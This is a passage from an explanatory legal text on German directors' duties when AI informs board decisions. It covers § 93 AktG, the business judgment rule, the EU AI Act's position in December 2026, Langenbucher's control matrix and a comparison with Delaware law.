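Many commercial models stay fixed until the supplier releases a new version, whereas Strohn assumes that a system keeps changing as it learns in use. The outputs of fixed models remain hard to explain, but a supervisory board can ask who tests each new version before the company relies on it, and the managers can answer. Error rates and test results also allow at least a partial risk assessment, although Strohn thinks that nobody can make a valid one without access to the black box.

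### From ethics rules to the duty of care

In his Glasgow lecture, Möslein expected the non-binding AI principles of 2019 to make directors' duties more specific. He compared the guidelines of the European Union's expert group with the OECD's recommendation and found that they largely overlap. Both call for human control, technical robustness, transparency, accountability, protection of individual rights and a contribution to the public good.

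Courts have little experience and no settled line of cases on what a careful director does with AI, so they may turn to the standards that experts have already agreed on. Möslein called this a "hardening of soft law". A principle that humans are responsible for the proper functioning of technology could then shape the duty of care, and the principle of explainable AI could shape what shareholders are entitled to know.

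This is plausible because § 93 AktG is so open. A court has to decide what "diligent and conscientious manager" means, and industry standards and expert guidance are natural sources for that. But the ethics rules fit only partly, because they chiefly protect people whom AI affects, while directors owe their duty of care to the company. Möslein himself found the relevance of the public-good principle largely unclear. Even explainability would not settle the black-box dispute, since the rules call for it only "as far as possible".

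### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

Legislation has since made some of these principles binding more directly. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the expert group's guidelines in its recitals and turns several of their themes into legal duties. It distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Most companies are deployers. Möslein says a board must build the Act's requirements into its oversight. Because directors have to ensure that their company obeys the law, a board that fails to do this may also breach its duty of care under § 93.

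Some of the most demanding duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, give the following position for companies that use AI:

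| Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring or emotion recognition at work | Eight bans apply since February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child abuse material, since 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | Applies since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Transparency, for example about deepfakes | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
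| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The literacy duty is the one most companies will notice. They originally had to "ensure" that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and compliance with that is easier to prove. The transparency rules are narrower. For example, a company that publishes a realistic AI-generated video of its chief executive must disclose that the video is artificial. According to European Parliament Research, certain providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content.

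The postponed rules come closest to Möslein's list. A deployer of a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. It will also have to ensure that the input data under its control suit the system's purpose, which resembles Langenbucher's engagement with the data. According to the National Law Review, the postponement covers AI in employment and credit assessment. The Act's specific duties on credit scoring will therefore not apply to Langenbucher's bank for a year, but banking supervision and discrimination law already do. So does data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, as Claus (2026) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Corporate Governance*.

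The delay also affects the technical control that Langenbucher expects. European standardisation bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for providers. A board choosing a system therefore has few recognised standards to rely on.

As Möslein observed, the Act has no specific provisions on AI in board decisions, and this is still true. Its list of high-risk uses does not include recommending takeover targets, so a company that deploys such a system will not have more duties from December 2027. The company must support the AI literacy of the people who operate the system, but § 93 AktG still governs how carefully directors must examine its recommendation.

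## The business judgment rule when AI informs a decision

Möslein applies the business judgment rule to decisions informed by AI through the rule's requirement of adequate information. An AI forecast is information, so a board may base a business decision on one if it has checked that the forecast is plausible. It is harder to say whether a board acted on adequate information if it could have obtained a forecast but did not.

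### How much information is enough

Collecting information costs money, and a director who weighs that cost against the likely benefit is making a business decision. Möslein takes this point from *In re RJR Nabisco* (1989), in which Chancellor Allen of Delaware called the decision about how much information is prudent "itself a business judgment" and thought courts were poorly equipped to make it. On this view, courts should normally let directors decide whether to pay for an AI forecast, as they do with hiring a consultant.

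Directors must still meet a minimum standard of preparation. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of an American company had agreed to sell it after a meeting of about two hours. The Delaware Supreme Court found that they had breached their duties, and Möslein stresses that the court based this finding only on their poor preparation, not on the substance of the deal.

Countries set this limit differently. In Möslein's comparison, Italy, Austria and Switzerland are relatively strict, while England and the United States are more generous. An English judge held in 1899 that directors are liable only if they are "in a business sense culpable of gross negligence". Möslein expects German courts to examine how directors gathered information only in exceptional cases, where the directors acted unreasonably.

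German judges have sometimes gone further. Besides the 2008 decision on GmbH managers, Langenbucher cites one from 2013 in which the Federal Court of Justice again seemed to demand all conceivable information, though she notes that these rulings remained isolated. The scholars who want courts to hold back point out that boards often decide under time pressure. Langenbucher adds that a board can spend almost unlimited time improving its information without helping the shareholders. Facts that somebody already knows may be worth finding, but if nobody can know the answer yet, as with customers' reaction to a new product, she thinks further research makes sense only if it allows a useful estimate of the risk.

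The dispute affects whether boards must use AI. If a board had to exhaust every available source, it would already have a duty to use AI, with no obvious limit. It would have to buy every relevant AI forecast on the market, including those from competing suppliers. Möslein expects the duty to grow gradually, which makes sense only on the milder reading of the Act.

### From permission to duty

In 2017 Möslein found it difficult to establish that directors had a duty to use AI. Few boards used it, so a director who did without it was hardly acting unreasonably. The systems were also expensive, had to be laboriously adapted to each company, and did not always predict better than humans. But he thought such a duty was likely to develop in the near future. As AI spread through boardrooms, using it would become the accepted standard, and directors who did not use it would eventually breach their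 duty of care. He saw a precedent in information governance, where boards were increasingly responsible for setting IT targets and overseeing IT security.

Holger Fleischer, another company lawyer, agreed in 2018. According to Langenbucher, both men expect the law to increasingly require boards to consult AI, whether or not anyone can explain the forecast. Their position is incompatible with a general ban on black-box AI, because a board cannot have a duty to consult a system it is forbidden to use.

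A duty to be informed can only require directors to obtain an AI's prediction, and they would remain free to disagree with it. The argument therefore does not support a duty to *delegate* to AI, the possibility Möslein raises in his 2017 heading. It also does not establish a breach, because a board without adequate information only loses the protection of the business judgment rule. A court would still have to find that a diligent manager would have consulted the AI.

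In *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz zur vorbereitenden Unterstützung von Leitungsentscheidungen des Vorstands einer AG*, Telle (2023) separates these possible sources of a duty. He examines the business judgment rule, the general duty of care, and an analogy to the organisational rules for banks and the duty of listed companies to have a risk management system. A company might also bind its directors through its articles, the board's rules of procedure, a director's contract or an internal AI policy.

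As a more modest starting point, Telle also considers it part of good corporate governance for boards to examine in future *whether* to use AI to prepare their decisions. A board could examine the question and decide against using AI. Such a duty is much easier to justify today than a duty to use AI, because it requires little of directors and leaves the business judgment with them.

Windorf (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Aktiengesellschaft*, prefers a sliding model to a fixed rule. Under this model, the board's rights and duties depend on the state of the technology and how the company uses the system in the particular case. He rejects classifying AI legally by level of autonomy, as on the scale from assisted to autonomous AI that Möslein borrowed from PwC, because it would not suit the discretion company law gives boards. On his approach, a duty could arise for one task in one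 industry long before it arose elsewhere.

A text on supervisory boards on the website of the Regierungskommission DCGK, the commission behind the German Corporate Governance Code, says that no duty to use AI in decisions exists yet. It adds that whether a supervisory board used AI appropriately could matter more under the business judgment rule as the systems become more capable. KPMG Law's *Business Judgement Rule in the use of AI* says that using AI can sometimes be unavoidable for managers.

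### Möslein's three conditions today

Of Möslein's three reasons from 2017, cost has weakened the most, because any director can now put a question to a language model for very little money. In *Ownership and Trust*, Langenbucher (2024) compares this with looking something up on Google, provided that the question is well defined and the director has a basic idea of what the system can and cannot do. A system that predicts the company's own market costs more, because the company must find suitable data, adapt a purchased model to them and train the staff who work with it.

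The general objection that machines predict badly has also become weak, because AI has improved enormously since 2017. But a board still needs to know how well a system predicts the specific matter the board is deciding. Langenbucher's example is a bank that wants to close branches. If the AI was trained only on data about one bank's customers in one region, it may describe those customers very well and still be wrong about everyone else.

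The spread of AI among boards is the hardest condition to assess, because the available figures mostly measure use by companies as a whole. Windorf cites a 2019 PwC survey in which mainly companies with more than 500 employees or more than €1 billion in revenue used AI. A manufacturer that uses AI to inspect its products counts as a user in such a survey, even if its directors have never consulted a system about strategy. Windorf also quotes Pauline Lindwall, a member of several supervisory boards, who in 2021 still described introducing AI on those boards as a major challenge for the coming years. Neither source shows that consulting AI is standard practice on German boards.

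Wide use is also a doubtful test of whether directors have a duty to use a tool. Directors may buy forecasts mainly to protect themselves from liability, and if enough of them do so, buying forecasts becomes standard whether or not the forecasts are any good. A court should therefore give more weight to whether a tool works than to how many boards have bought it. A duty would then probably arise first for narrow tasks with results that people can check, such as searching thousands of contracts before a takeover for clauses that let customers leave. A duty to use AI in judging whether the takeover is a good idea is much less likely.

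### A €40 million purchase

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. A management board is considering buying a competitor for €40 million and estimates the chance of losing the whole amount at 20 percent. A supplier offers an AI forecast for €300,000. The forecast would help the board avoid some bad purchases, lowering the chance of a total loss to 15 percent.

The forecast reduces the expected loss from €8 million (20 percent of €40 million) to €6 million. After paying for it, the company is €1.7 million better off on average. The forecast would pay for itself even if it lowered the chance of a total loss by only 0.75 percentage points.

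The calculation leaves out false alarms, so a board that turns the forecast down may be less careless than it looks on these numbers. Suppose that in 10 out of 100 such cases the forecast also led the board to reject a purchase that would have earned €20 million. The company would then forgo €2 million on average, which would cancel the whole saving, and the €300,000 would be wasted.

The directors do not know these percentages for certain and have only a supplier's claim and perhaps some test results. Under § 93 AktG, a court therefore asks what they could reasonably believe when they decided, and does not recalculate with hindsight. If the supplier had tested its system only on American retail chains and the competitor makes machine tools in Bavaria, the directors could reasonably decline to spend the €300,000. They would not lose the rule's protection merely because the competitor later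 failed. Equally, a board that bought a well-tested forecast, examined it and still lost €40 million may have done nothing wrong.

Even if the directors should have bought the forecast, they are liable only if the company suffered its loss because they did not. On the original figures, 20 out of 100 purchases fail without the forecast and 15 still fail with it, so the forecast would not have prevented three out of four failures. Telle treats causation as a separate requirement of liability, which includes the defence that the damage would have occurred even if the board had acted lawfully.

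**The board ignores the forecast.** The board is allowed to go ahead with the purchase against the advice of a forecast it has bought for €300,000. The directors might know, for example, that the competitor has just sold the loss-making division on which the forecast relies, and they should record this reason. If nobody opened the report, they will struggle to show that they thought their information adequate, because they ignored information they had just paid for.

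**The board follows it blindly.** Now the forecast is favourable and the directors approve the purchase without asking any questions. Langenbucher thinks a board is likely to face liability if it relied excessively on a flawed prediction and this led to a bad business decision. The flaw may lie in biased training data, in a model that someone should have adapted to the company, or in the goal that the developers set for the system. An AI trained to predict whether a company will become insolvent within three years can be right about the competitor without showing whether the purchase is worth €40 million, as the directors would have learned by asking a single question.

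The business judgment rule does not cover legal questions. If the AI reports that the purchase needs no approval from the competition authorities, the directors must still take proper legal advice and check it as *Ision* requires. They may not break the law because the expected profit exceeds the likely fine. Windorf also rejects "useful" breaches of the law, even if an AI recommends one, though he treats cases where the law is unclear separately.

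Langenbucher's example of discriminatory lending also shows that a board can easily mistake a legal question for a business risk. Suppose the bank programs its AI to disregard protected characteristics such as sex and religion. The AI may still use substitutes for them, such as first names or what customers do on Saturdays, and in a black-box system even its developers may not be able to tell. The board might argue that it has recognised this uncertainty and weighed the profit against the risk of lawsuits, as with any other uncertainty. Langenbucher rejects this argument because it is not the board's job to estimate the probability of breaking the law and then act according to its appetite for risk. Whether the bank may use the system depends on what the discrimination rule requires. A court might be satisfied that the bank blocked the protected characteristics, or it might prohibit black-box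 systems for this purpose.

### Langenbucher's control matrix

Langenbucher generalises from such cases in what she calls a control matrix, a chart that indicates how closely a court should review a board's decision. The vertical axis, "trust", shows how much discretion the law gives the board, with business decisions at the top and legally prescribed decisions at the bottom. The horizontal axis, "ownership", shows to what extent the board reached the decision itself. A board that used only ordinary technical aids scores high, one that consulted employees is in the middle, and one that merely retraced an outside adviser's reasoning scores low. Review is lightest where both values are high and strictest where both are low.

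She places one AI example in each corner:

| | Low ownership | High ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Algorithmic trading that the board no longer monitors: closer review | AlphaFold prompts an investment in a new drug: lightest review |
| **Low trust** | AI carries out most of a bank's risk management: strictest review | AI screens e-mails as a first step in compliance: closer review |

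In the AlphaFold case, the board compares the cost of failed research with the profit from a successful drug, as it would for any other investment. Trading also involves business decisions, but there the board has given the AI a free hand. The risk of error is no longer confined to one part of the decision, so it is much harder to price. (Langenbucher leaves the special rules for banks out of this example.)

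In the e-mail case, an AI searches internal messages for suspicious patterns. The company may have a legal duty to look for misconduct, which reduces the board's discretion. But the AI only provides a first indication, and the board remains responsible for the investigation that follows. In the bank's risk management case, the board has little discretion and merely accepts what the AI proposes. Langenbucher considers this case the closest to *Ision* and would apply the strictest plausibility check to it.

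The ranking of the two middle cases is not settled. In 2023 Langenbucher wanted stricter review for the e-mail screening than for the unattended trading, but in 2024 she described the standards for the two as similar.

One advantage of the matrix is that nobody has to decide whether an AI is a tool, like a pocket calculator, or an adviser, like a lawyer, because the AI's position in it depends on what the AI contributes to the decision. A large decision can also be split into parts that are placed separately. If a bank reorganises its lending around an AI, loan pricing belongs near the top of the matrix and compliance with discrimination law near the bottom.

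Langenbucher and Möslein disagree about the line between preparing and taking decisions, but both let AI inform the board, want directors to check its output and insist that the board keep the final say. Her 2024 paper also moves closer to his limit. In 2023 she saw an unlawful surrender of authority only where a board gave up its power to decide altogether. She now includes a board that "formally or effectively" commits itself to following an AI's recommendation, and cites Möslein in support. Where a board has not committed itself in this way, the matrix distinguishes by degree instead of using his line between preparing and taking decisions.

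However, the ownership axis is weak because it measures several things at once. In the AlphaFold case, ownership is high because the AI contributed little. In the lending case, Langenbucher gives an explainable model a high score and a black-box model a very low one, although both may contribute equally to the decision. She also writes that a board which painstakingly checks its information fully owns the decision. A court would then have to assess how well the directors checked a forecast before it could decide how strictly to review their conduct.

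The Stock Corporation Act does not contain such a scale either. As Langenbucher acknowledges, it applies one general standard of care to every kind of support. The matrix is therefore a proposal to the courts. Boards cannot yet rely on it, but it is a sensible guide to where directors should spend their time.

### Delaware and the German courts

In her 2024 paper, Langenbucher extended the matrix to Delaware, the leading jurisdiction for American companies. There too, the board must manage the company and has wide discretion in business decisions. But Delaware has an express rule on advice, § 141(e) of its General Corporation Law. Directors may rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees and committees. If they rely on anyone else, they must reasonably believe that the person is competent, and the person must have been selected with reasonable care. The directors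 in *Van Gorkom* did not get this protection.

The rule does not easily cover reliance on an AI, because an AI is neither an employee nor any other "person". Directors would probably be safer if a qualified employee examined the forecast and presented it to them, since they could then rely on the employee's report. Langenbucher adds in the slides for *Ownership and Trust* that Delaware's rule, like the German one, assumes a critical discussion with a human expert.

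Delaware courts review the sale of a company more closely than ordinary business decisions, whereas German law treats the sale as a business judgment but requires the shareholders' consent. In Delaware, the plaintiff must prove that the board failed to gather appropriate information. In Germany, the directors must prove that they gathered it, so they have more reason to keep a record of what they asked an AI and how they tested the answer.

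German case law offers directors little specific guidance. In 2020 Möslein knew of no judgment on AI in a board's decision, and in 2023 Langenbucher wrote that the legal framework was still at its very beginning. The decided case in her matrix is *Ision*, which concerned human lawyers. A director defending an AI-based decision in a German court must therefore argue largely from judgments about human advice and about the information managers need.
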